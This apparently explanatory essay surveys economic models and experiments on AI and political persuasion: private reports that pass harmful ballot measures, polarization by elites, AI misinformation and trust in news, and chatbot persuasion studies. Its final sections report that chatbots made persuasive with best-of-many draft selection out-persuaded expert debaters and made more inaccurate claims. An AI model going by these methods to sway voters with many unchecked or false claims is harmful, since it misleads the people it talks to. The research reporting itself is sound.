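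Private reports help the campaign because it can avoid winning more votes than a measure needs to pass. A voter will approve at most 30 harmful measures along with the 30 beneficial ones, so three voters will cast at most 90 votes for harmful measures. With a public study, all three voters approve the same harmful measures, so 30 pass. With private reports, the campaign can win just two votes for each harmful measure, so 45 pass. In a large electorate, a majority is barely more than half of the voters, so the campaign can pass almost 60 harmful measures, and the approval rate approaches 90%.

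| Out of 100 | Public study | Private reports, three voters | Private reports, large electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures each voter approves | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Measures that pass | 60 | 75 | about 90 |
| Votes that are right, per voter | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Outcomes that are right | 70 | 55 | about 40 |

Each voter's belief is correct given the report they saw, so the campaign hasn't manipulated anyone. Yet private reports lead to worse decisions than no information, since uninformed voters would reject everything and be right 70% of the time.

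If a measure needs m votes out of n, the highest approval rate the campaign can achieve is the prior multiplied by (n + m)/m, up to a maximum of 100%. Stricter voting rules therefore protect voters. In a large electorate, requiring two-thirds of the votes instead of a simple majority lowers this rate from 90% to 75%. If the measure needs every vote, private reports are no better for the campaign than a public study.

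The campaign also has to coordinate the reports. If three researchers ran independent studies that each passed 3/7 of harmful measures, and each reported to a different voter, approval would be 58%, slightly less than with one public study. In a large electorate, about 43% of voters would approve a harmful measure, so it would almost never win a majority, and the approval rate would fall towards 30%. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, likewise finds that a sender facing a voting committee does no better with private persuasion than with public.

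This scheme requires only two versions of a report, which a campaign could write with little or no help from AI. The campaign must also be able to deliver them privately and, as with a public study, commit to following its rule.

Commitment becomes unnecessary if the voters are a little less doubtful to begin with. Suppose they start at 40%. The campaign tells all three voters that a beneficial measure is good. When a measure is harmful, it tells two of them, chosen at random, that it is good and admits the truth to the third. A voter who hears "good" then has a belief of

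0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 50%

and approves. Every measure passes, so the campaign has nothing to gain by breaking the pattern, although its messages are only cheap talk. This equilibrium is fragile. A campaign that cared even slightly about its margin of victory would say "good" to the third voter as well, and "good" would then mean nothing. It also fails for voters who start at 30%, because hearing "good" would raise their belief only to 39%.

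Private messages suit a campaign trying to win a vote because it gains nothing from support beyond a majority. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, study a seller who sends each potential buyer a private message. If each additional buyer is worth more to the seller than the last, as might be true for a messaging app, the seller should, by contrast, make favorable messages coincide as much as possible. When the buyers are all alike, this amounts to sending one public message.

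### Voters who ask when their vote matters

The three voters could do better by considering how the others will vote. When a voter receives a favorable report, the other two will both approve the measure if it is beneficial, but only one of them will if it is harmful. The voter's own vote therefore changes the result only if the measure is harmful, so a strategic voter rejects it despite being 50% sure that it is beneficial. Economists call this the swing voter's curse.

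Kerman and colleagues show that the campaign's best response is to win over one more voter than it needs, so that no single vote is decisive. With three voters, that means persuading all of them, and approval returns to 60%. In a larger electorate, having to persuade one extra voter lowers approval only slightly.

| Voters | Public study | Private reports, voters follow their own belief | Private reports, strategic voters |
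|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| 11 | 60% | 85% | 77% |
| 101 | 60% | 89% | 88% |

Strategic voting can therefore protect a small committee much better than a national electorate.

Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Pivotal persuasion*, consider strategic voters who each lose something by voting yes, some more than others. The sender still gains from private messages, mostly by getting those who lose least to approve when they shouldn't. But it cannot guarantee approval unless at least one voter, deciding alone, would have approved without persuasion. This limit doesn't apply when voters simply follow their own beliefs. In a large electorate, a campaign can get every measure past such voters once their prior reaches one-third.

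An earlier version, *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015), explains how a sender can keep the support of strategic voters. Each voter belongs to several possible winning majorities and cannot tell from their own message which one the sender has assembled.

Voters' strategic thinking can also backfire. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Large Elections*, study voters who have different preferences and some information of their own. They find that a sender who gives voters the right additional private information can bring about any outcome in some equilibrium, including the opposite of what fully informed voters would choose. The sender does this by influencing what voters infer from the possibility that their vote is decisive.

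### Voters who compare messages

Voters can also protect themselves by showing each other what they received. If two of the three voters always compare reports, they end up with the same belief and vote the same way. The campaign can't win without both of them, so it has to persuade them together, and approval drops from 75% to 60%. *Persuading Communicating Voters* (Kerman and Tenev, 2022) gives an example with a slightly higher prior, in which one such pair lowers approval from 83% to 67%, the same level as with a public message.

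More communication among clients does not always make them harder to persuade. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) describes a company that needs five of nine clients to adopt its software. The clients initially believe there is a one-in-three chance that the software is good. If they don't talk, the company succeeds 93% of the time. If eight of them form four pairs that share reports, it succeeds 89% of the time. But if all nine sit in a circle and each sees both neighbors' reports, the success rate returns to 93%. It falls to 67% only when every client sees every report.

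Two clients in a pair see the same reports, so the company cannot give them different beliefs. In the circle, no client sees everything that another sees, and the company can again persuade some without persuading others, but only if it knows exactly who talks to whom. A campaign would rarely know that about a whole electorate, though a platform might know much of it.

A public archive of campaign messages could work like the case where every voter sees every message, provided that voters or journalists read it. Private conversations with a chatbot would normally not appear in such an archive.

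### A public message that divides voters

When voters have different interests, a campaign can target them without private messages. In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara consider a proposal that benefits one of three voters and harms the other two, when nobody knows in advance who will benefit. Suppose the winner gains 3 and each loser loses 2. With no information, each voter expects to lose 1/3 and votes no. With full information, the two losers vote no.

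The politician instead commissions a study that publicly identifies one of the losers, chosen at random. Each of the other two voters now has a 50% chance of being the winner and expects to gain 0.5, so they both vote yes. The proposal passes every time, although it always harms two of the three voters. Everything the study reveals is true and public, so a ban on targeted advertising would not prevent this.

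### Why a government might want a divided public

Unlike a campaign with one measure to pass, a government has to win majorities repeatedly, sometimes for policies it did not expect to want. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how such a government, which the paper calls an elite, would shape public opinion if it could pay to do so.

In each period, the elite finds out which of two policies it wants. It gains 1 if that policy is adopted, which requires the support of at least half the public. It can shift a share x of the public from one side to the other at a cost of kx², so moving twice as many people costs four times as much. Opinion then stays there until someone moves it again. The elite doesn't know which policy it will want next.

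In the final period, an elite without a majority will raise support to exactly 50% if that costs less than the 1 it stands to gain. It will therefore move opinion by at most √(1/k), which is 10 percentage points when k is 100. If better persuasion technology cuts k to 25, this maximum doubles to 20 points.

Suppose that one period earlier, k is 25 and 65% of people support the policy the elite currently wants, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the other policy next period. If the elite leaves opinion alone, it may later have to spend 25 × 0.15², or 0.56, to win over enough people. The expected cost is half that, 0.28. If it lowers support to 60% now, it spends 0.06 immediately and expects to spend 0.125 later, for a total of about 0.19. So the elite pays to weaken a majority that agrees with it, because a smaller majority is cheaper to reverse.

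When k is 100, the elite leaves support at 65% because reversing that majority later would cost more than it is worth, and preparing to reverse it would also cost too much. Kunievsky proves that, over an unlimited number of periods, a single elite never moves opinion farther from an even split, and that once opinion is evenly split, the elite leaves it there.

Kunievsky also argues that cheaper persuasion makes the elite move opinion farther at each step. The proof holds the future value of each level of support fixed, as if persuasion became cheaper only for the current period. If it stays cheap, the elite has less reason to prepare for a change of policy, because it can move opinion cheaply later. In the two-period example, these effects cancel out when opinion starts close to the middle. From 58%, the elite moves support to about 55% whether k is 100 or 25. Cheaper persuasion matters more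 when opinion starts farther from the middle. From 65%, the elite acts only when persuasion is cheaper. Kunievsky's numerical solutions show the elite intervening from a much wider range of starting points as costs fall.

"Polarization" in this model means only that the public is evenly split. People on the two sides might hold their views weakly and get along well.

### Two elites that take turns

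Kunievsky adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy, and lets the two govern in turn. An evenly split public is then less attractive to the first elite, because its successor can change the policy at no cost. The first elite may instead try to build a majority so large that the second won't find it worthwhile to reverse the policy. This takes 60% support when k is 100 and 70% when k is 25.

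The table applies Kunievsky's formulas for two periods to an elite that has an even chance of wanting the same policy next time.

| Support for the policy the first elite wants now | Its choice when k = 100 | Its choice when k = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Leaves it at 60% | Raises it to 70% |
| 40% | Leaves it at 40% | Raises it to 50% |

In the first row, cheaper persuasion reduces polarization. A 60% majority used to be safe from the second elite but no longer is, so the first elite pays 0.25 to enlarge it. In the second row, cheaper persuasion increases polarization. Winning a majority used to cost as much as it was worth. It now costs only 0.25, so the first elite wins one even though the second elite can easily take it back.

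If persuasion becomes cheap enough, a majority of any size can be overturned. In this example, once k falls below 4, the second elite would pay to reverse even unanimous public opinion. Kunievsky's numerical solutions for long horizons show opinion converging to an even split when costs are low.

### Can anyone buy opinion at a known price?

These predictions assume that an elite knows what each shift in opinion will cost. The basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that this cost depends heavily on how the persuasion reaches people. They treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped arguments into its conversations moved that vote by about 1 point, with a margin of error that includes zero. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points, but that conversation took place in a survey that people were already taking.

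Kunievsky also assumes that moving opinion costs the same in either direction. In the open conversations, supporters of a basic income moved about twice as far against it as opponents moved towards it. In the hidden campaign, opponents moved farther than supporters, probably because arguments for a basic income were easier for the chatbot to work in than arguments against one. An elite that estimated its costs from one method could badly misjudge the costs of the other.

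The effects of persuasion also fade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If an elite lowered support from 65% to 60% and the effect faded at the same rate, support would return to about 63% within a month. Maintaining an even split could therefore require constant spending, making it worse insurance than the model implies. Kunievsky's model also assumes that only the governing elite can move opinion, whereas real opponents keep campaigning when they are out of power.

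The incentive to keep majorities small may still be real. But I would not use the model to predict how quickly AI will divide a country, because nobody has measured the kind of cost curve it requires.

### What tests of personalized messages measure

Fears about targeting often concern personalized arguments, which a language model can write for each voter at almost no cost. In early studies, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found little gain from personalization, while some other researchers found substantial gains.

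*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from May 2024, one on immigration and one on politics in schools, each with about 1,800 Americans. GPT-4 wrote some participants a generic message arguing against their existing view. For others, it was given details such as age, religion, income, occupation and party, and tailored the message to these details without mentioning them. The persuasive messages and conversations typically moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored messages did not clearly outperform the generic ones. The experiments were large enough to detect an advantage of roughly 1.5 to 2 points, but not a much smaller one.

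With nearly 77,000 British participants, Hackenburg and colleagues could measure a smaller effect. They tried personalizing messages by giving models information about the participant, training models on personalized conversations, and choosing replies with a system that predicted what would persuade that person. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

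*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence on tailoring as mixed. It cites a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but also large studies that found tailoring had little benefit over good generic prompts. Based on the larger experiments, a campaign currently has little reason to expect much from tailoring its arguments to personal details.

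These results are much weaker evidence about the private reports in the three-voter example. Argyle and colleagues summarized the main argument of each message and found that the arguments were largely the same in the tailored and generic versions. GPT-4 had changed how the arguments were presented, whereas the ballot campaign changes what each voter learns.

Each voter approves 60% of measures whether the campaign uses a public study or private reports, so an experiment that measured average opinion by surveying voters individually would also miss the benefit of targeting. The benefit appears only in the vote's result, because the campaign arranges for the mistaken approvals to form majorities. To test this, researchers would have to give members of the same group different evidence, let them vote, and count how many harmful measures pass.

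## General distrust and the value of trusted sources

Readers who have grown skeptical can stop believing the news altogether, or they can rely on the few sources they still trust. Honest publishers lose readers in the first case and may gain them in the second. Employers on Freelancer.com did something like the second when they gave more weight to applicants' past ratings.

### When AI makes every outlet less accurate

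*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) models readers who want accurate news and therefore prefer outlets with less error in their reports. AI-generated fakes add Δ to the error of every ordinary outlet. A trustworthy outlet can catch some of the fakes, so they add only αΔ to its error, where α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a reader divides their time between a newspaper and a website in proportion to each one's precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. The newspaper starts with a variance of 1 and the website with 2, and AI adds 2 to the variance of any outlet that doesn't protect itself.

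| | Newspaper's error variance | Website's error variance | Time spent on the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Newspaper stops none of the new error | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| Newspaper stops half | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| Newspaper stops three-quarters | 1.5 | 4 | 73% |

In the last row, the newspaper is less accurate than it was before AI, so the reader is right to trust it less. But they spend more time on it than before, because the website has gotten worse faster. Trust in an outlet can therefore fall while demand for it rises.

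The example leaves out the possibility that the reader gives up on news. Suppose the reader also has a hobby, which AI doesn't affect and which initially takes as much time as the newspaper. The newspaper then starts with 40% of the reader's time and drops to 35% in the last row. To keep its 40%, it would have to stop 90% of the new error. Distrust helps a good newspaper much more when its readers would otherwise read something worse than when they would otherwise read no news.

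Campante and colleagues also consider outlets that choose how much to spend on keeping fakes out. Better outlets spend more, and spending generally rises as misinformation increases. Trustworthy outlets can also charge higher prices.

### A quiz about fake pictures

The researchers tested the idea with Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. In February and March 2025, the newspaper emailed its subscribers an invitation to take a short quiz and invited 1% of its website visitors through a pop-up window. Of the 17,199 people who took the quiz, 16,195 were subscribers.

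Participants received one of two quizzes at random. The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify which ones were made by AI. The control group saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to name the countries they showed. Both quizzes took about four minutes. The control group got 88% of its answers right, while the treatment group got 28%, barely better than guessing among the four options.

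| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | Up 0.31 standard deviations |
| Trust in a typical outlet, including Süddeutsche Zeitung | Down about 0.05 standard deviations |
| Amount readers said they would pay | No detectable change |
| Daily visits to the paper's site, first three days | Up 2.5% |
| Daily visits, days 16 to 20 | No detectable change |
| Still subscribing after five months | Up 1.1 percentage points |

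The last three rows cover about 6,000 participants whose answers the researchers could link to the newspaper's records. After five months, about 4% of the control group had canceled their subscriptions, compared with about 3% of the treatment group. Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping these subscribers would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

The effect on subscriptions is harder to explain than the effect on visits. It grew from 0.4 points after two months to more than 1 point after five, although the extra visits had faded within weeks. In February 2026, the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no lasting effect on concern or trust. Perhaps a brief change of attitude lasted long enough for some subscribers to renew, or perhaps the quiz changed something the survey didn't measure.

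The estimates for visits and subscriptions are both only slightly more than twice their standard errors, so a replication would be useful. The team ran a much larger trial at the same newspaper in September and October 2025, registered in the AEA RCT Registry as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). The researchers planned to email a third of the subscribers an article and quiz on how to spot fake videos, email another third a different article, and send the rest no email. Shortly after registering, they raised the planned sample from about 100,000 to about 150,000 subscribers. They had not posted results when they last updated the entry in October 2025, and they reported none when they presented the first experiment in July 2026.

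### Readers who already had a source they trusted

Nearly all the participants in the first experiment paid for a respected newspaper. The control group rated their trust in it at 2.91 out of 3 on average, compared with about 0.25 for X and TikTok. These readers did not need to search for a reliable source when the quiz worried them.

The quiz raised concern equally among the newspaper's heaviest and lightest readers, but only the heaviest readers visited more often afterwards. So even among subscribers, it mainly strengthened an existing habit. The experiment provides little evidence about people without that habit, who may be the ones who give up on news.

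Because the quiz came from the newspaper, it may also have made the newspaper look like an expert on fakes. In the model, readers move to the trusted outlet because the alternatives have become worse. The experiment did not make the alternatives worse; it changed only what readers thought of them.

### When false stories are cheap to produce

A trusted newspaper can gain readers while the total supply of accurate news shrinks. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) model that supply in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*. Publishers can produce true or false stories, and they earn advertising revenue from visits. Only a share ω of readers can tell the difference, and these readers spend no time on false stories. A false story costs a fraction θ of what a true one costs.

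If both kinds of reader value news equally, publishers produce only true stories as long as θ is greater than 1 − ω. This is because, when all other stories are true, a false story attracts only the readers who can't tell it is false, so it earns 1 − ω times as much as a true one, while costing θ times as much to produce.

Below that point, publishers produce both true and false stories. False stories don't replace all the true ones, because readers who can tell the difference spend more time on each true story when there are fewer of them. The next table assumes that half of readers can tell the difference, and uses the values from Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's illustrations for how reading time and production costs grow with the number of stories.

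| Cost of a false story, relative to a true one | Share of new stories that are false | True stories produced |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 0% | 100 |
| 40% | 56% | 68 |
| 30% | 82% | 47 |
| 20% | 94% | 31 |
| 10% | 99% | 19 |

Fewer true stories appear because readers who can't tell true stories from false ones spread their time over many more stories, so each true story earns less. The last column shows only the immediate effect. News goes out of date, and reporters need existing knowledge to produce more of it. If a shock leaves the stock of accurate information too low, new reporting can't replace what becomes obsolete, and the stock dwindles to nothing and doesn't recover, even if the shock was temporary.

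AI can reduce the supply of news even if nobody lies. When an assistant answers a question using a newspaper's reporting, the reader may never visit the newspaper. If the share of reading that bypasses publishers rises from 20% to 40%, their revenue from a given amount of reading falls by a quarter. In this example, the number of true stories also falls by a quarter. Readers may be better informed at first, because the assistant helps them make more use of existing information, but they can end up worse informed as publishers produce less. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argue that assistants' mistakes currently protect publishers, because readers still need to consult the original sources.

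The prediction about false stories depends heavily on how well readers can detect them. If AI tools let 80% of readers tell true from false, false stories would be profitable only if they cost less than 20% as much to produce as true ones. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet presume that AI currently does more to disguise falsehoods than to expose them, but they call this an open question.

### Information pollution

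Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, reach a similarly bleak conclusion by comparing low-quality content with pollution. They assume that AI can replace skilled workers in producing bad content but only assist them in producing good content. If AI accounts for 80% of the cost of a bad article and 10% of the cost of a good one, a 10% fall in the price of AI makes the bad article 8% cheaper and the good one only 1% cheaper. Their assumption guarantees such a difference only once AI is cheap enough relative to labor.

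In the model, cheaper AI leads to more bad content and leaves society worse off, which Zhang and Zhang call the "Paradox of AI Progress." They give three reasons the market doesn't correct this. Producers of bad content don't bear the harm they cause others by destroying trust. A platform that profits from engagement may remove too little bad content. And a reader who checks a claim makes the whole market more reliable but gets only a little of the benefit, so readers check too little.

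The conclusion depends partly on the assumption about labor, which becomes less likely to hold as models improve. An AI system that could do more of a good reporter's work would also make accurate news cheaper to produce. It would still need access to unpublished facts, such as what happened at a closed meeting.

### Whether readers know whom to trust

The main difference between these pessimistic models and Campante and colleagues' model is reputation. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume that a publisher's future profits don't depend on what it publishes today, so a publisher loses nothing later by lying, and readers who can't judge a story can't rely on the publisher's name instead. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge that reputation might be an important extension and cite the German experiment as evidence. Zhang and Zhang treat trust as a single stock that all producers share, so one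 producer's bad content reduces trust in the rest. In Campante and colleagues' model, readers know which outlet is trustworthy before they open it, and the outlet keeps the benefit of its own accuracy.

The reputation assumption fits Süddeutsche Zeitung, whose subscribers know it well, better than it fits local news. Many websites now imitate local newspapers, with names like the Detroit City Wire, and publish automated content that promotes a political agenda. A study led by the Yale political scientist Kevin DeLuca found that almost half of readers preferred such sites to traditional ones, as Harvey reports in *Pink slime alert*. If readers can't tell an honest local paper from an imitation, the honest paper gains little from its accuracy.

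AI assistants can also summarize reporting without naming the source, so readers don't learn which newspaper to rely on next time. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet add that assistants sometimes attribute claims to newspapers that never made them, which can damage the reputations those newspapers have earned.

How a publisher earns money also matters. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet leave out subscriptions, but in the experiment with Süddeutsche Zeitung, the most valuable effect for the newspaper was keeping subscribers. A few well-known papers could keep their subscribers while publishers that depend on advertising close. That would fit both the experiment, which studied one newspaper's readers, and the models of the total supply.

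Readers without a trusted outlet may still be able to rely on each other. In Kranton and McAdams's *Social Connectedness and Information Markets* (2024), people judge a story partly by how many of the people they follow have shared it. If people share 60% of the true stories they see and 40% of the false ones, each share multiplies the odds that a story is true by 1.5. If distrust makes people choosier, so that they share 30% of true stories and 10% of false ones, each share multiplies the odds by 3. This works only if the people sharing are real and decide independently, which the AI swarms described earlier would undermine.

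### Warnings that lower belief in true news

To turn to better sources, people have to tell them apart from worse ones, but warnings about false news often make people doubt all news. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested this in 2022 with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, tips on judging news, news coverage of misinformation, or no warnings or advice. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale.

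In the United States, ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points and in true claims by 0.13. Fact-checks that named the politician responsible lowered belief in false claims more, by 0.35 points, and in true claims slightly less, by 0.11. Only fact-checks improved Americans' discernment. In Poland, none of the posts improved discernment, and ordinary news coverage made it worse. The effects in Hong Kong were too small to distinguish from chance.

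A warning that lowers belief in true and false claims equally does more harm than good if most of what people read is true. Suppose a reader sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and a warning makes them 10 percentage points less likely to believe any story. They will reject 9.5 more true stories and only 0.5 more false ones. If AI filled the reader's feed until half of the stories were false, the gains and losses would be equal. So how skeptical people should be depends on where they get their news.

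Warnings about AI appear to have a similar effect, though the evidence is weaker. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 897 Canadians. Some watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fake a news story. Others watched a video about making art with the same tools, or no video. Participants then looked at four real news items and four AI-generated ones and said whether each event had happened.

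The video about fake news raised the odds that people called an item fake by 16%, or about 4 percentage points in probability, with no sign that the effect differed between real and fake items. It did not improve people's ability to tell the two apart, which was barely better than chance in every group. However, this analysis treats each person's eight answers as independent. When Tulin and colleagues compared individuals' overall tendency to answer "fake," the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

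People may lean towards doubt even without a warning. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, none of whom had received an intervention. Participants generally rated true news as much more accurate than false news. They were also somewhat better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true. They mainly doubted news that didn't suit their politics.

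That lean may result from how researchers choose the false stories. Most of the studies took them from fact-checking websites, which may favor claims that are easy to recognize as false. In three papers, participants instead rated headlines that were collected as news outlets published them and shown soon afterwards. These participants were worse at telling true from false, and leaned towards believing too much. Fresh headlines seem closer to what readers of AI-generated news would face, so most of the evidence probably overstates how well those readers would tell true from false.

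People's survey answers may also differ from their behavior. After the quiz in Germany, participants visited Süddeutsche Zeitung more often, even though the quiz had lowered their trust in it by about as much as their trust in TikTok. The drop in trust alone would have looked like indiscriminate doubt.

The effects of a single warning also may not last. Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again after a week and found that all the effects had disappeared. Most of the posts had not affected trust in institutions such as journalism and science even at first. But real audiences hear warnings repeatedly, and none of these experiments measured the effect of hearing them for years.

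### Calling real evidence fake

General distrust helps anyone who wants to discredit real evidence. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, studied politicians who respond to true scandals by calling them fake. Such a politician might suggest that nobody can know what is true any more, or rally supporters by accusing opponents of inventing the story.

Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports on five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. When people read about a politician's scandal, the claim that it was fake reduced opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points, to between 32% and 34%. When people saw the scandal on video, the claim had no significant effect on opposition. The claim didn't reduce trust in the media in either case.

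Bayes' rule shows why the result for video may not last. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that a politician took a bribe, and that a recording emerges for half of guilty politicians. If fake recordings emerge for 1% of innocent politicians, a voter who sees a recording should think the chance of guilt is 93%. If fakes emerge for 10% of them, that falls to 56%. A real recording is then much less persuasive, even if the politician never claims it is fake. Brookings similarly expects that false claims of deepfakes might become more effective as people become more aware of actual deepfakes.

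The politician's denial is cheap talk, so it should have no effect of its own, but it did have one in the experiments with written scandals. The denial may have reminded people that fake stories exist, which is consistent with careful reasoning by people who had overlooked that possibility. Or some people may have taken the politician's word for it, which would be manipulation.

A source that can authenticate recordings becomes more valuable as fakes spread. Suppose a newspaper publishes every genuine recording it receives but mistakenly publishes 5% of the fakes. If fakes emerge for 1% of innocent politicians, publication raises a voter's belief that a recording is genuine from 93% to nearly 100%. If they emerge for 10%, publication raises it from 56% to 96%. With more fakes, readers are slightly less sure that a published recording is genuine, but they learn far more from the newspaper's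 decision to publish it.

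## What experiments on AI political persuasion show

Most of the theory's predictions describe what happens after senders and readers have adjusted to each other. Experiments on AI persuasion measure effects before that adjustment, because researchers change what each participant reads but not real campaigns' strategies or the participant's expectations about them.

In the first ballot example, a favorable analysis raised the voter's belief from 30% to 63%, but only to 46% once the voter knew that harmful measures had become more likely to come with a favorable analysis. An experiment that showed voters the analysis would find an effect of 33 points before they noticed the change and 16 points afterwards. The first result would correctly measure how persuadable the voters were that day, but not a year later.

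An experiment can also find strong persuasion in a market where senders mislead nobody. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, investors know how much firms exaggerate, their beliefs are right on average, and firms gain nothing by inflating their reports. But if researchers secretly added one unit to a firm's report, investors would raise their belief by 0.8 units, because they would allow only for the usual exaggeration.

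### What each prediction implies

A single effect size is weak evidence of which equilibrium readers are in or heading for. The pattern of results on repetition, warnings, false claims and opposing messages is better evidence, because the theory's main predictions differ on what these should do.

| Prediction | Effect of one message | Repetition | Warnings | True and false claims | Opposed messages |
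|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers ignore messages | None | No effect | No effect | Neither persuades | Belief stays put |
| Readers subtract exaggeration | Only claims stronger than expected persuade | Effect fades as readers learn what to expect | No effect on readers who already subtract enough | Readers recover the truth from inflated claims | Readers correct each side separately |
| Competition reveals the truth | Large if the facts are new | No further effect once the facts are out | Little effect, because readers can check | True claims persuade more | Belief moves to the truth |
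| Senders manipulate readers | Large, whatever the facts | Effect lasts or grows | Effect shrinks | Both persuade | The side with more messages wins |

### How far a conversation moves opinion

In the largest of these experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a language model for an average of nine minutes, and rate it again. The conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points across conditions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. These results rule out the first row of the table for people who are paying attention.

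Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model, while others talked to the same model. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5.

The study also tested how much more persuasive a determined sender could make a chatbot. The researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 drafts of every reply and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for the openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Based on Wojtowicz's model, we might expect cheap drafts to help senders search for persuasive arguments, and here choosing from about a dozen drafts was enough to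 increase persuasion.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues tested conversations about candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Stafford's *Language models are persuasive*, they found that language models shift people's positions.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign advertising in a 2026 study of 19,145 Americans. They measured the share of people who supported a policy, so their figures are not comparable with changes on a 100-point scale. On immigration, conversations with chatbots moved that share by 20 percentage points, and a video of a human advocate moved it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. This second comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the minimum-wage video blank, so the researchers took the ad's effect from their previous study and adjusted it for differences between the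 samples.

The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a chatbot typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns. An ad that moves 13.5% of viewers in a minute or less may still be more persuasive per minute of a voter's time.

### Experts against machines

Comparing chatbots with skilled people helps show where the chatbots' advantage comes from. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. Many later tried again after practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. The researchers also tested canvassers from a British fundraising firm, ordinary members of the public, and the best performers from a persuasion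 tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Persuader | Average rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

Without limits, the AI answered in under a second and wrote an average of 294 words per reply. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

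Comparing the AI with and without limits is the closest these experiments come to testing abundance. The AI needed only more arguments than a world-class debater in the same conversation, not better ones. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and 12 with limits. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so a participant who tried to check all 37 claims would have had about 23 seconds for each, including reading time.

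The AI models in these contests included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The newest models in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and the newest in Chen and colleagues' work were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, which went on sale later.

Size alone poorly predicts how much more persuasive such a model would be. Hackenburg and colleagues found that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Chen and colleagues found that effects varied widely among models of the same generation, from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

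### Whether the claims have to be true

If people were checking claims or working out what the sender had left out, accurate claims should persuade them more than inaccurate ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found little sign of this. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between the kinds of persuader they tested, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05.

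The 2025 experiments found that persuasive models also made more mistakes. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A version of Llama told to invent facts made slightly more false claims than one told to give information, but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims. Participants seem to have been persuaded by the claims without considering what the model had left out, a mistake the receiver in Wojtowicz's model also makes.

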